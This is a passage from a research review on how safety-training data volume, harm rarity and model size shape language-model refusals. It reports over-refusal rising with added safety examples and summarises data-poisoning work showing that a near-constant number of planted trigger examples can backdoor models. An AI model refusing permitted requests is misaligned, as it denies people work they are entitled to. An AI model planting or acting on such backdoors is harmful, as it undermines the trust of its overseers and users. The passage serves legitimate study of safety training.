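| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 examples, and over-refusal hardly changed. In the fine-tuning experiments by Pham and colleagues, however, over-refusal rose noticeably as they added safety examples. The content of the examples may explain the difference. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training on reasons alone kept its advantage at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

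More data can make a model less safe. In the *DataRx* experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that this happened with the noisy BeaverTails data, and sometimes even with the cleaner Aegis data. They suggest that the selected Aegis examples covered too few patterns of risk and that the model overfitted to those patterns.

Dose curves like these are also commonly flawed because a larger dataset usually means more training steps, so part of the benefit may come from the extra training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own tests. It is less of a concern for Bianchi and colleagues' results, because even 2,000 safety examples made their dataset only a tenth larger.

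The main problem for rare harms is that the curves average over many kinds of request. If a harm makes up one in 1,000 of the available safety prompts, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it, yet the average could still look excellent. A flat curve also doesn't show that the model has learned to handle every harm safely. If a rare harm makes up 0.5% of the test, going from total failure to perfect safety on it would lower the overall rate of unsafe answers by only half a percentage point.

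*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) comes closer to showing how the number of examples affects safety on individual harms. It trained part of a model on 20, 50 or 100 safe examples from each of four categories, including cybercrime and psychological harm, and also tested the model on other categories. In one version of the model, the safety score for physical harm rose from 80.0 to 87.8 as the number of examples grew, but the score for violence fell from 87.0 to 79.0. In two other versions, the score for physical harm changed by less than 6 points and did not rise steadily. Twenty examples per category may already have provided most of the benefit, but these results don't include a model trained without safe examples, so they don't show how much the first 20 contributed.

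### Why counts of planted examples are a poor guide

Research on harmful examples planted in training data suggests that their number can matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this across models of different sizes and cite earlier work in which larger models learned from fewer examples.

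However, these experiments mostly test memorization. The planted examples teach a model to behave differently when a fixed trigger appears, and the test uses the same trigger, so the model only has to recognize it. A model could pass a safety test that repeated a training prompt in the same way. Souly and colleagues' models generally did not react to similar-looking triggers, as expected if they had memorized the original. Requests for forged notes have no fixed phrase in common, so the number of examples needed to teach a trigger doesn't show how many would teach a model to decline forgery.

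### Rarity and size together

Comparisons of finished models suggest that size matters less for safety than how developers train them. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families and concluded that a model needs some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, but that post-training matters more than size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that refusal patterns differed more between families than between sizes within a family.

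Small models can be hard to score as well. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers during fine-tuning even as it complied with more requests. Its answers may have been too incoherent to judge reliably. A study of model size could therefore mistake a lack of ability for safety, or the reverse.

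Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of safety data and the size of the model in separate experiments. Their method, which introduces training examples in stages, outperformed ordinary preference training by a wider margin in larger Qwen3 models. It also worked on a dataset about four times as large as their original one. They did not vary how often a particular harm appeared, so the results don't show whether larger models need fewer examples of a rare harm.

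Nobody appears to have varied both how often a harm appears in safety training and the size of the model. Huang and colleagues' study comes closest, but its tasks did not involve harm. A direct test could replace a few harassment examples with examples of a missing harm, as suggested earlier, and repeat this across several sizes of one model family. The researchers would test each model on the original prompts, new requests of the same kind, and harmless requests that resemble them.

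Each model size would also need a version trained on no examples of the harm, because a larger model may decline more of these requests even without that training. If size mainly helps models memorize, larger models would need fewer examples to decline the original prompts but not to decline new ones. If size also helps them generalize, they would need fewer examples for both kinds of prompt, without declining more of the harmless requests.
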